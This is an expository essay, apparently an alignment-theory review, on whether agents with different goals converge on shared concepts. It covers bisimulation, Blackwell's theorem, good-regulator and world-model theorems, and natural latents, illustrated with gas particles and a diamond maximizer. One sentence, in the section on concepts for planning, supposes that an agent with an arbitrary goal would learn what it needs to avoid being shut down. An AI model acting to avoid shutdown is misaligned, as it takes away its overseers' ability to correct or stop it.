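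To check his understanding, Harwood asked whether an agent that values particular atoms being in exact positions would still use the natural abstractions, because the way the universe works would otherwise cause it to fail. Wentworth agreed with nearly all of this, but said an agent could in principle do without them, using far more computation. Another commenter proposed that abstractions just vary in how much computation they take. Wentworth instead said that an agent can reason at the low level, which is correct but takes a lot of computation, or use an abstraction that doesn't match the world, which makes its predictions wrong and its actions worse. "Reasoning which is both cheap and correct routes through natural abstractions", he wrote, though agents have some freedom in which ones they use. Harwood said this expressed more clearly what he had been trying to say about constraints.

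But how much work a concept saves depends on what the agent wants to work out. "Top half" lets A replace 36 instructions with a couple of general rules, but it saves B nothing. There are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, ways to choose which pixels should be black, and each is the target of some possible goal. Nothing about the board makes any of these groupings more natural than the others.

The board is an unusual world, though, because nothing on it happens unless the program acts, and every action affects exactly one pixel. There is nothing to predict, so concepts are useful only for describing the goal. Suppose instead that flipping a pixel flips its whole row. Both systems now need the concept of a row because of how the board works, and both should flip a row if more than three of its pixels are wrong. They still differ on which pixels are wrong, because each compares the row with the pattern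 its own goal specifies.

Another commenter pointed out that the systems might play on the same board. A would then have to learn about the middle square to predict what B will do, which matters to A because their goals conflict on 18 of the 36 pixels. Similarly, an agent with a microscopic goal that shared a planet with people would have reason to learn what people want, even if it didn't care whether they got it.

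### Merging states that lead to the same rewards

Reinforcement learning offers a more exact way to study how goals affect concepts. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, is the kind of world that Turner and colleagues' theorems describe, except that rewards can also depend on the action. If there are too many states to compute with, researchers often merge them into blocks (state aggregation) and solve the smaller problem. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) begins with a strict rule for merging, called bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each block of bisimilar states. An algorithm can find the blocks by starting with all the states in one block and repeatedly splitting blocks whose states differ in these rewards or probabilities.

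The goal therefore directly affects which states share a block. Ferns and colleagues give an example with four states, *s*, *t*, *u* and *v*, and only one action. If no state yields a reward, all four are bisimilar. If only *v* yields a reward, however small, it needs its own block, and *s* and *t* can share a block only if they have exactly the same chance of leading to *v*.

This rule is too strict for most purposes, since a difference of one in a billion is enough to separate two states. Ferns and colleagues replace it with a distance, which is zero for bisimilar states and small for states that are nearly so. With the weights they suggest, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the distance between states *s* and *t* is

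d(*s*, *t*) = max over actions *a* of [(1 − γ) · |r(*s*, *a*) − r(*t*, *a*)| + γ · D(*s*, *t*, *a*)]

Here r is the reward, and γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much the agent values the next step's reward relative to the present one. D measures how different the futures of *s* and *t* are. It is the smallest total movement of probability needed to make the probabilities of the states that follow *s* match those of the states that follow *t*, where each movement counts as the amount of probability moved times the distance between the two states. The definition refers to itself, but one can compute the distances by starting with them all at zero and applying the formula repeatedly.

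Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 whenever particle 3 is on the left and 0 otherwise. The gas mixes so thoroughly between steps that the particle is equally likely to be in either half next time, wherever it is now. "Left" and "right" then have identical futures, so D is 0. With γ = 0.9, the distance between them is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. The expected total discounted reward is 5.5 from "left" and 4.5 from "right". Merging the two states gives an estimate of 5, which is off by 0.5 for each. For a more patient agent, with γ = 0.99, the distance is only 0.01.

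The distance grows if the particle tends to stay in the same half. If it has a 90% chance of being in the same half at the next step, the distance is about 0.36 (again with γ = 0.9). If it never leaves that half, as in a cold solid, the distance is 1, the largest possible. So under the same reward function, the particle's position matters far more in a crystal than in a gas, where it is almost irrelevant.

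Which large-scale quantities matter to an agent depends on what it can do as well as on its goal. Suppose the mixing gas also has a fixed temperature, either hot or cold. If the agent can only watch, a hot gas and a cold gas that both have particle 3 on the left yield the same reward now and the same prospects later. The distance between them is 0, and the agent can ignore temperature. If the agent also has a piston that pushes a cold gas entirely into the left half but stalls against a hot one, it can collect the full reward at every later step with a cold gas, but only half on average with a hot gas. The distance rises to 0.45, although the reward function is the same.

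The model assumes that the agent can always see which state it is in, which is not true of an agent that can't locate particle 3. The amount of computation also grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of states. *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes* explores faster approximations for this reason, but no approximation would let an agent compare all the microstates of a gas. The agent would have to begin with a coarser description that it got in some other way.

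### Choosing a description to fit the question

In *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2014) judge a description partly by how much computation it requires. A scientist starts with a detailed system, a quantity to forecast, a measure of accuracy, and weights for how much each future time matters. The scientist then chooses a set of macrostates, a rule that assigns microstates to them, a rule for how the macrostates change, and a rule that turns a macrostate into a forecast. The best choice is the one that best balances the accuracy of the forecasts against the resources needed to compute them and take the initial measurements.

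On this definition, two people who want to forecast different things about the same system may need different macrostates. For example, someone who wants to know where a flock of birds is going can follow its centre of mass and doesn't need to know where each bird is. Someone interested in one particular bird would want a description that includes that bird and probably its neighbours. But Wolpert and colleagues remark that temperature and pressure predict many quantities of interest with very little effort.

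Crutchfield, James and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding and Designing Complex Systems*, replied that earlier work had already solved much of this problem. That work defines causal states, each of which groups all the past observations that lead to the same forecast. They are the smallest set of states that keeps everything in the observations that helps with prediction. Crutchfield and colleagues also objected that Wolpert's framework gives no method for finding the best macrostates, and that it overlaps with an older theory of data compression that allows some errors.

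Causal states depend on what the observer measures, but not on which of those measurements it cares about, because the states can be used to forecast all of them. That seems to favour Wentworth. But Crutchfield and colleagues say that Wolpert's definition yields the causal states only when accuracy matters a great deal and the amount of computation matters very little. An observer that has to limit its computation must discard some useful information, and what it should discard depends on what it wants to forecast. This is a problem for the argument that agents converge because they all need to economize, since having to economize also makes their goals matter more. A gas is a special case because almost any agent can store the three numbers that describe it, whereas a model of an economy takes more storage.

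Shalizi and Moore's criterion is that macrostates should forecast their own future as well as the whole history would. The goal matters only at the start, when the observer chooses what to measure and predict. After that, which variables to add or drop depends only on the system's dynamics. The coarsest set that meets the criterion is unique, but a different starting set will generally lead to different macrostates.

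The criterion can also remove variables, including ones the observer cares about. It removes any variable that changes too erratically between observations for its present value to help predict its next one. For a litre of ideal gas observed once a year, it removes even pressure and internal energy. An observer who checked once an hour which half of the box particle 3 was in would get results as random as coin flips. This observer would end up with a single macrostate that contains every microstate, and nothing in the procedure would lead them to measure pressure.

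Shalizi and Moore find an advantage for large-scale variables that doesn't depend on anyone's goal. In a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, it takes 33.3 bits to specify the internal energy, and 28.9 of them (87%) are useful for predicting the energy a millisecond later. A full description of the microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits. Only half of that information is useful for predicting the microstate a nanosecond later, and practically none is useful after a millisecond. Internal energy therefore predicts its own future far better than the microstate predicts its own, but it doesn't help predict where particle 3 will be.

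Shalizi and Moore also ask why temperature is useful for describing almost every system. Many other variables are less versatile, such as the average direction of the rod-shaped molecules in a liquid crystal, which is meaningless in most other materials. They say they have no explanation and know of no one who does. The natural abstraction hypothesis would need an explanation, because temperature is among its best examples.

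### Martians on Wall Street

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed an example of observers that don't need to simplify. He asked the philosopher Daniel Dennett to imagine Martians who can predict everything that happens on Wall Street by following subatomic particles. They know the closing Dow Jones average days in advance, without ever supposing that anyone has a belief or a desire. Dennett discussed the example in his essay "True Believers", which Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes at length. Nozick meant it as an objection to Dennett's view that to have beliefs is, roughly, to be a system whose behaviour others can predict well by attributing beliefs to it. As *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains, on that view a person would be a believer relative to us but not relative to the Martians.

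Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors. They can predict how the broker's fingers will move on the telephone and the vocal cords will vibrate. But they may not notice that countless other movements, even by other people, would have affected the market in the same way.

Dennett also describes a prediction contest. A woman learns by telephone that her husband is bringing his boss home within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears her predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. To make the same prediction, the Martian has to calculate every interaction along the way, including how the car slows at an intersection five miles from the house and avoids a collision. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian who didn't know about beliefs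 and desires.

The contest is good evidence that concepts such as "husband" and "promise" save an enormous amount of work. Chaos would ruin real Martians' predictions long before the car arrived. The stockbroker example is less helpful for predicting what an agent with a microscopic goal would do. All those ways of placing an order have the same effect on the market but different effects on the atoms of the broker's fingers. A Martian that cared about those atoms could accept that Dennett's pattern exists and still not want to treat the movements as interchangeable. It would need the pattern if it wanted to influence the market with little computation, perhaps to raise money for equipment.

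### Concepts for planning and extra concepts for the goal

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett contrasts centres of gravity with "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. Both points are well defined, but engineers use centres of gravity constantly and almost nobody needs the sock centre. An agent whose goal was to move the sock centre a mile north, however, would have to keep track of it. The agent would also need to understand laundry, luggage and people, and it would need centres of gravity if it had to stack suitcases.

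An agent with a microscopic goal would probably be in the same position. If it has many ways to act and its goal is hard to achieve, it has good reason to learn about temperature, machines and the people around it. Wentworth's argument is convincing for these planning concepts, and the piston example shows that they can matter even for a goal about only one particle. But his argument doesn't make the goal itself natural. The agent also needs some way to represent what its utility function scores, and other agents may have no use for that representation.

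How much an agent needs beyond ordinary concepts depends on its goal. The diamond maximizer needs hardly anything extra, because chemists already have the concept of a carbon atom bonded to four others. An agent that cares about particle 3 needs a way to distinguish that particle from its neighbours, which is easy in a crystal but practically impossible in a gas. An agent with a patternless goal needs the table of scores itself, which is far too large to store. If the table also covers surroundings the agent can't control, the agent has little reason to learn ordinary concepts either, beyond those it needs to avoid being shut down.

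## Which information serves many goals at once

An agent with limited memory must choose which information to keep, and the best choice can depend on its goal. *Natural Abstraction*, a forum post from October 2023 (not the critique of Wentworth's programme with nearly the same title), studies this choice with a model that statisticians and economists have used since the 1950s. The agent observes the state of the world, writes itself a short message, forgets everything else and acts on the message alone. The post asks when agents with different utility functions would want to keep the same information.

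### The message model

Let p(*x*) be the probability that the world is in state *x*. An encoder φ gives the probability φ(*y* | *x*) of writing message *y* in state *x*, and a policy π gives the probability π(*a* | *y*) of taking action *a* after reading *y*. The utility U(*x*, *a*) depends on the state and the action. The value of an encoder for a given goal is the expected utility under the best policy:

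V(φ) = max over π of Σ p(*x*) · φ(*y* | *x*) · π(*a* | *y*) · U(*x*, *a*)

An encoder that always writes the same message in the same state partitions the states, so it is a coarse-graining. For any single goal, some partition does at least as well as a noisy encoder with the same number of messages. The model is only interesting if there are fewer messages than actions, because otherwise the agent could write down the best action.

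Each extra message raises the value of the best partition until there is a message for every action that is best in some state. This is true even for goals that look all-or-nothing. Suppose a safe has a five-bit password and explodes after a wrong attempt. An agent with a one-bit memory can't store the password, but it can record whether the password is 00000. If all 32 passwords are equally likely, the agent will open the safe one time in 32 and otherwise leave it alone.

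### Blackwell's theorem

Some encoders are at least as good as others for every goal. If an agent can produce the messages of encoder φ′ by taking the messages of φ and adding noise, then φ′ is called a garbling of φ. In symbols, there is a rule *g* such that

φ′(*y*′ | *x*) = Σ *g*(*y*′ | *y*) · φ(*y* | *x*)

where the sum runs over the messages *y*. Blackwell's theorem is that φ is at least as good as φ′ for every utility function if and only if φ′ is a garbling of φ. The "if" part is easy, because an agent that has φ can add the noise itself and then act as it would have with φ′.

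The other direction took longer to prove. Blackwell proved it in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), but only for worlds with two possible states. Sherman and Stein then proved it for encoders with finitely many messages, and Blackwell removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953). Demuynck gives a short version of the proof in *Informativeness and Blackwell's theorem* (2026). Each encoder allows a set of behaviours, where a behaviour is a table of the probability of each action in each state. Suppose φ′ allows a behaviour that φ doesn't. The behaviours that φ allows form a closed convex set, since an agent can mix two policies by tossing a coin, so a flat surface separates this set from the behaviour outside it. The coefficients in that surface's equation, one for each pair of state and action, make up a utility function for which φ′ is strictly better than φ.

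So if φ is at least as good as φ′ for every goal, it must allow every behaviour that φ′ allows. One such behaviour is announcing the message φ′ would have produced. An agent with φ can do this only if some rule, called a garbling, turns φ's messages into those of φ′ with the right probabilities.

In the four-particle box, suppose one gauge shows how many particles are on the left and another shows which half particle 3 is in. An agent that has to guess particle 3's half is right 11 times in 16 with the first gauge and always with the second. If it has to guess the number on the left instead, it is always right with the first gauge but only 3 times in 8 with the second, which is no better than guessing "two" without looking at either gauge. Neither gauge is a garbling of the other, so which one is better depends on the goal.

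The first gauge also provides about twice as much information about the microstate (2.03 bits against 1), so counting bits doesn't settle which gauge to prefer. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives a case where the instrument that provides more information leads to a lower reward. There are three states, with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. No action gives a reward in state 0, one action gives a reward of 1 in state 1, and another gives a reward of 1 in state 2. Instrument A reads "high" a third of the time in states 0 and 1 and always in state 2, so it can't distinguish 0 from 1. Instrument B never reads "high" in state 0, does so two thirds of the time in state 1, and always does in state 2. B provides 0.66 bits about the state and A only 0.31, but the agent's average reward is 0.5 with A and 0.375 with B. B is good at detecting state 0,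 where the choice of action makes no difference, but it often confuses states 1 and 2, where the choice does matter.

### A goal for every partition

Garbling one partition into another means merging some of its groups, so one partition is at least as good as another for every goal only if it is finer. When two different partitions have the same number of groups, neither is finer than the other, so each is worse than the other for some goal.

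Every partition is the best of its size for some goal. If an agent earns 1 for naming the group that contains the microstate and 0 otherwise, knowing the group lets it earn 1 every time, and no other partition of the same size does. There are 1,096,190,550 ways to sort the 16 microstates of the four-particle box into five groups. Counting the particles on the left gives one of these partitions, and each of the others is better for some microscopic goal. Only the partition that lists all 16 microstates separately is at least as good as every other partition for every goal.

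Agents with the same beliefs and abilities can still disagree in this way. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* shows that the result still holds when the available actions and the probabilities of the states are fixed and only the utility function varies.

Even an agent with a single goal can need unrelated concepts at different memory sizes. Suppose a particle is equally likely to be in any of six cells, arranged in two rows and three columns. The agent can name either the particle's row or its column. It earns 4 for the correct row, 5 for the correct column, and nothing for a wrong answer.

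With two messages, the agent should record the row, which earns 4 every time. Recording whether the particle is in the first column or one of the other two would earn 5 only two times in three, or 3.3 on average, and using one message for a row and the other for a column would average 3. With three messages, the agent should record the column, which earns 5 every time. Keeping the two row messages and adding one for a column would average only 4.3. Since knowing the row gives no information about the column, an agent that gained a third message would replace its old concept with an unrelated one instead of refining it. *Natural Abstraction* shows that an agent may have to replace its concepts like this any number of times as its memory grows.

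### When the agent learns its goal late

Blackwell's theorem compares encoders across goals, but each agent in the model has one goal and knows it before writing the message. Wentworth's "Gooder Regulator" theorem, from *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, concerns an agent that learns its exact goal only after writing the message.

The name refers to a 1970 paper by Conant and Ashby, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". Wentworth considers this title badly misleading. Conant and Ashby proved, roughly, that the best regulator, if it has no unnecessary randomness, always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. A device that merely copied its input would count as a model by this standard. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that a device that did the same thing in every state would also count.

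In Wentworth's version, the agent first receives some data about a system and decides what to remember. Later it receives a second piece of data, which determines the game it is playing, and then it acts. The theorem assumes that the agent plays optimally and remembers as little as it can without playing any worse. The agent's posterior is the set of probabilities it should assign to the system's states after seeing the first data. The theorem also assumes that the possible games are varied enough that, whenever two sets of first data lead to different posteriors, the best moves differ in at least one game.

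The agent's memory therefore distinguishes two sets of data exactly when they lead to different posteriors. When the posteriors differ, the best move differs in some game, so an agent that had forgotten which set it saw would play badly in at least one of the two cases. Remembering a difference that doesn't affect the posterior would waste memory, because the best move would be the same in every game.

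An agent reads the number *n* of particles in the left half of the four-particle box and later has to bet on which half particle 3 is in. Particle 3 is on the left with probability *n*/4. If the agent knows in advance that the odds will be even, one bit is enough, because it only has to remember which side to back. If the odds could be anything, it has to remember *n*, since any two values of *n* require different bets at some odds.

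How much the agent must remember depends both on what it can measure and on what the later games could be about. For the four-particle box, the theorem gives these numbers of distinct memories:

| What the agent measures | Games about the microstate | Games about the number on the left | Games about particle 3's half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every particle's half | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| The number on the left | 5 | 5 | 5 |
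| Particle 3's half | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the games can depend on the microstate and the agent can see the microstate, the agent has to remember everything, so the theorem does not favour large-scale concepts. Large-scale quantities become relevant when the agent's instruments are limited, as in the second row of the table. The posterior for a litre of air assigns a probability to each of an astronomical number of microstates. But if the agent can measure only pressure, volume and temperature, any two sets of data with the same three readings lead to the same posterior, so three numbers specify it. An agent with sensors for the density in a million small regions might have to remember a million numbers for games about the gas as it is now. For games about the gas an hour later, collisions would have made most of those numbers useless. This fits Wentworth's reply to Soto that observers can't choose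 their macrostates.

The theorem determines which observations the agent treats alike, but not how it represents them. *Natural Abstraction* corrects Wentworth on this point. The memory "3" is a label, not a list of 16 probabilities, and knowledge of what it implies can be built into the part of the agent that chooses actions. The theorem also doesn't identify what to drop if the agent has too little memory to keep the whole posterior, and at those memory sizes different goals again favour different partitions.

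In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) approach Conant and Ashby's idea differently, by having an observer interpret the agent. Because the interpretation comes from the observer, their theorem can cover agents with no obvious internal model, but it is also weaker evidence about which concepts such an agent uses.

### Most goals instead of all goals

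One contrived goal is enough to stop a partition from being best for all goals, so we can ask about most goals instead. *Natural Abstraction* does this using symmetric probability distributions over utility functions, meaning that relabelling the states or outcomes in certain ways doesn't change how likely a utility function is. It proves that one encoder does at least as well as another on average if, after some such relabelling, the first makes possible everything the second does.

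If the distribution treats all states alike, a partition's average usefulness depends only on the sizes of its groups. Counting the particles on the left divides the states into groups of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. There are 12,612,600 partitions with these group sizes, and all are equally useful on average.

An agent that had to choose a partition before learning which patternless goal it had would do slightly better with some physically meaningless partitions than with the number of particles on the left. Suppose every pair of microstate and action has an independent, normally distributed score with mean zero. The average score over a group of *k* microstates then has a spread proportional to 1/√*k*, and the group's share of the total is proportional to *k*. The expected value of a partition is therefore proportional to the sum of the square roots of its group sizes. This sum is 8.4 for the particle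 count and 8.9 for any partition into four groups of three and one group of four.

The same information starts to be useful for different goals once the goals share a world where different actions can lead to the same outcomes and utility depends only on the outcome. For example, the last section's piston stalls against a hot gas, so any agent that has a use for the piston also has a use for knowing whether the gas is cold, whatever it wants the gas for.

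*Natural Abstraction* constructs a world in which this agreement is complete, so an agent's concepts depend on the size of its memory, measured in possible messages, and not on its goal. The state has two unrelated features, one with four possible values and the other with five. Each action works only if one of the features has a particular value, and actions that depend on the four-valued feature also fail at random 1% of the time. Agents with four messages should all track the four-valued feature, whatever outcome they want, because this gives them a 99% chance of getting it. Tracking the other feature would give them only an 80% chance, since two of its values would have to share a message. Agents with five messages should all track the five-valued feature, because they can then get the outcome they want every time.

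The post also shows that, for random goals, if encoder φ makes possible *n* suitably separate copies of everything φ′ does, then the probability that φ is optimal and φ′ isn't is at least *n* times the probability that φ′ is optimal and φ isn't. This is the same kind of argument as Turner and colleagues' theorems about power, applied to the choice of what to remember. φ may still be optimal for few goals, as long as φ′ is optimal without it for even fewer. Ranking encoders by which is better for most goals can also be circular. In the post's example, A beats B for most goals, B beats C, and C beats A.

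*Natural Abstraction* describes the version of the hypothesis it proves as "especially weak". The model leaves out distance, the effect of one part of the world on another, and limits on computation. Wentworth's reasons for expecting agents to share concepts depend on all three, so the results are not much evidence against him. They do show that averaging over goals gives no reason to expect shared concepts, so the reasons have to come from physics and from what agents can do.

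### Recovering a world model from what an agent can do

Richens and colleagues start from an agent's abilities instead of its memory. Their world has a finite number of states, and the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then immediately turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

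Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 1/2 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. In that sense the agent contains a world model, although the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan.

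The method offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a valve opens 70% of the time when the agent turns it. In each bet, the agent can succeed either by pressing a red button and then getting at most *r* openings in 100 attempts, or by pressing a green button and then getting more than *r*. A perfect agent will press green while *r* is below 70 and red from 70 upwards. The value of *r* at which its first move changes reveals the probability, without anyone having to watch the valve. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which is why the bound depends on δ.

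Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing about them. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* was the goal depth the agents could handle well on average. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) has since proved a version of the theorem that requires good performance only on average.

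The theorem has exceptions. An agent can fail to learn about very rare events, because they hardly affect its success. An agent that cares only about the next state needs no model, because it can know which action is best without knowing how likely that action is to work.

The theorem also takes the list of states as given, which matters for microscopic goals because it applies equally to any such list. An agent that meets many goals about furnace settings and stocks of graphite must have a model of furnaces and graphite, and an agent that meets many goals about microstates must have a model of microstates.

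Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see the state directly, provided δ is below 1/2. A competent agent whose goals are about hidden states, such as the positions of molecules, must still know how those states change, even if its observations reveal nothing about them. This doesn't hold when the goals are only about observations, so an agent that could meet many goals about gauge readings might know nothing about molecules.

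But that second kind of agent is unrealistic. The goals in Cifuentes's proof have no deadline, and the best strategy for them is mostly to act at random and wait for the right state to recur. With 100 particles that each have two positions, and a new random microstate every nanosecond, a given microstate recurs about every 40 trillion years on average. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if agents also had to reach their goals quickly.

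An agent with one fixed microscopic goal may fall outside these theorems for another reason. As *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) explains, the theorems treat an agent as a rule that turns each task into a policy, and they recover the world model by changing the task. If an agent's only goal is to have particle 3 on the left, there are no other tasks to compare. Always pushing the piston to the left may be its best policy under many laws of physics, so the policy reveals little about what the agent knows. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) similarly proves that if an agent falls far enough short on every goal in some set, its behaviour on those goals would be nearly optimal in some false model of the world.

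A fixed final goal can still involve many different tasks. The diamond maximizer has to find carbon, melt metal, keep its presses running and replace whatever breaks, and it often won't know which of these comes next. Its planning component is then in much the same position as Wentworth's agent or the agents that Richens and colleagues describe. A few tasks may be enough. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Richens, 2026) reports that agents trained on a handful of reward functions already encoded accurate models of several simulated worlds. One agent had learned only to move a jointed arm to set positions, but the model recovered from it was good enough to train near-optimal policies for goals about the arm's speed. By contrast, an agent that could keep particle 3 in place with a single unchanging routine would have only one task, and none of these theorems imply that it would have a concept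 of things like furnaces.

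## When one mind's concepts can be translated into another's

Two agents can make exactly the same predictions and still use different concepts to make them. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem well known. The agents can differ in their latent variables, which are quantities that an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of another agent's. If it is, anyone who knows the value of the second agent's variable can in principle work out the value of the first agent's.

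### Mediation and redundancy

Call the agents Alice and Bob. They both make predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and they give every combination of values the same probability. They may disagree about everything else. Each has a latent variable Λ that fully explains why X₁ and X₂ are related:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

This condition is called mediation. For someone who already knows Λ, seeing X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂.

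The other condition is redundancy. A variable R is redundant if either part of the world is enough to determine it, so that for some functions f₁ and f₂,

R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1

For example, any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle's frame may be enough to reveal the frame's colour. A latent variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent.

Wentworth and Lorell's main example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. If two pieces of the gas are far apart and each contains a great many molecules, either piece gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so the temperature is at least approximately redundant. It also mediates between the two pieces. Because of chaos, someone who knows the temperature learns practically nothing about the molecules in one piece by studying those in the other.

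### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

Let Λ be any mediator and R any redundant variable, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). For any fixed value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since both equal R, R is independent of itself, which is possible only if it has a single value. Each value of Λ therefore determines the value of R, so R is a function of Λ.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so every mediator determines it. Bob's latent is a mediator, so Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. If Bob's latent is natural too, each is a function of the other, so they carry the same information, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do. Bob could also be Alice after she adopts a new theory that makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂.

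No other latents have this guarantee. X₁ is itself a mediator, because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more from it about X₂. X₂ is a mediator for the same reason. Bob could therefore use a complete record of either part as his latent. For Alice's latent to be a function of every latent Bob might choose, it has to be a function of both X₁ and X₂ separately, which makes it redundant. This argument assumes that Alice's latent mediates. Without that assumption, a constant would also have the guarantee, since a constant is trivially a function of anything, as a commenter on the forum version of *Natural Latents* pointed out.

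Another commenter noticed that the two conditions can be split between the agents. If a human concept is redundant and an AI's latents mediate, the human concept is a function of the AI's latents. People could then in principle recover the temperature from the AI's model, even if the AI had no separate concept of temperature.

### When the conditions hold only approximately

Wentworth and Lorell measure a failure of redundancy by the conditional entropy H(R | Xᵢ), the average number of bits needed to specify R for someone who has seen Xᵢ. It is zero when Xᵢ determines R. They measure a failure of mediation by how many bits X₁ and X₂ still reveal about each other to someone who knows Λ. If these errors are at most ε_red and ε_med, then

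H(R | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

They work this out for a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The coin is flipped in two batches of 1,000, and someone notes which side came up more often in the first. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε_med is 0. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, since specifying it takes 1 bit for someone who has seen neither batch but only 0.058 bits on average for someone who has seen the second. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of 1/2, which make up 6% of the possibilities. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias needs at most about 0.12 bits to specify the majority.

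The majority isn't a natural latent, though, because it doesn't mediate. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900 too, and "mostly heads" doesn't capture this. Each batch carries about 3.9 bits of information about the other, and the majority accounts for less than one bit. The discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's *$500 Bounty Problem* includes a similar case, in which a coarse rounding of a coin's bias passes the redundancy test but fails mediation. Finer rounding explains more of the agreement between the batches but makes the rounded value harder to read off one batch.

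The unrounded bias mediates perfectly, but no finite batch determines it. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) uses a looser measure of redundancy: how much the second batch adds to what the first reveals about the latent. For a biased coin or die, the second batch adds about half a bit, however long the batches are, because doubling the data halves the variance of the estimate.

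Some error of this kind is almost unavoidable. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) connects natural latents to two quantities that information theorists defined in the 1970s. Gács and Körner's quantity is the most information that two observers can each extract from their own data while being certain to agree. Wyner's is the least information that a perfect mediator can contain. If Alice sees a fair coin and Bob sees a copy that is wrong one time in ten, they can extract no information on which they are certain to agree, but a perfect mediator needs 0.87 bits. Each observation provides 0.53 bits of information about the other. An exact natural latent exists only if all three figures are equal. If Bob's copy is perfect, they are all 1 bit, but replacing the copy with a random bit just 1% of the time reduces the first figure to zero.

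For a gas the error is negligible. A cubic centimetre of argon at room temperature and atmospheric pressure has about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ atoms, whose speeds determine the temperature to within about 5 × 10⁻⁸ degrees. An observer who knew only that the temperature was in a 100-degree range would gain about 29 bits of information about it from one cubic centimetre and another half a bit from a second. Temperature is therefore a good natural latent for any purpose that doesn't depend on its eighth decimal place.

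It took longer to settle whether the looser kind of natural latent always comes with a strict one, which either part nearly determines. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved this in 2025, but the proof had a fatal flaw. A new proof appeared about a year after the first. Gillen and Harwood also challenged a related result about drawing a new value of a latent from its probabilities given the data. Lorell (2025) responded in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* with a version that measures the errors differently.

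### The position of one atom

Now suppose Alice cares about the position of one atom in a gas. The atom is in the first of two separated pieces, and her latent consists of the temperature and the atom's position. This latent mediates between the pieces, since adding a detail about one piece doesn't make them dependent. But it isn't redundant, because someone who has seen only the other piece learns nothing about the atom's position. If Alice records the position as one of 1,024 strips, that person still needs all 10 bits to specify it.

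Bob can use the temperature alone as his latent. It mediates just as well and gives him the same predictions about both pieces as Alice, but it contains no information about where the atom is. So the theorem guarantees that Alice's concept of temperature translates into Bob's terms, but not that the variable her goal depends on does. In much larger world models too, nearly everything an agent uses for planning might translate while its goal does not.

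A concept that fails the test may still be translatable. The atom's position is a fact about X₁, so if Alice and Bob can both observe X₁ in full, Alice can point to the atom. This isn't possible in a gas, because nobody can observe X₁ in full.

Whether a concept can be translated also depends on how the agents divide up the world. Suppose X₁ is a diamond today, X₂ is the same diamond a year from now, and the atom is a nitrogen atom lodged among the carbon atoms. The atom will almost certainly be in the same site on both dates, so its site is redundant, and every mediator between X₁ and X₂ must determine it. More generally, Wentworth and Lorell say that if part of a system's state persists while the rest gets thoroughly scrambled, the persistent part is approximately a natural latent between the earlier and later states. In an isolated gas, that part includes the total energy, but in a crystal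 it also includes where the atoms are.

A goal about one atom in a solid can therefore be translated into Bob's concepts, provided that he makes the same atom-by-atom predictions as Alice. If he knows the diamond only from weighing it and looking at it through a magnifying glass, his data from the two dates don't depend on the nitrogen atom's site, and the theorem doesn't require his latents to include that site.

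Goals that count instances of a pattern are easier to translate. If someone breaks a diamond in two, the bonding arrangement that the diamond maximizer counts can be learned from either half, so the arrangement is redundant. The total count is not redundant, because the size of one half can't be learned from the other. But anyone who has the concept of the arrangement can define the total by counting. The theorem helps less with a squiggle that the agent has not yet made. If the world contains no such squiggles, the concept would not help to explain any of Bob's observations.

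A patternless table of scores fails completely. The score depends on the whole microstate, so knowing everything about X₁ but nothing about X₂ doesn't help to estimate the score.

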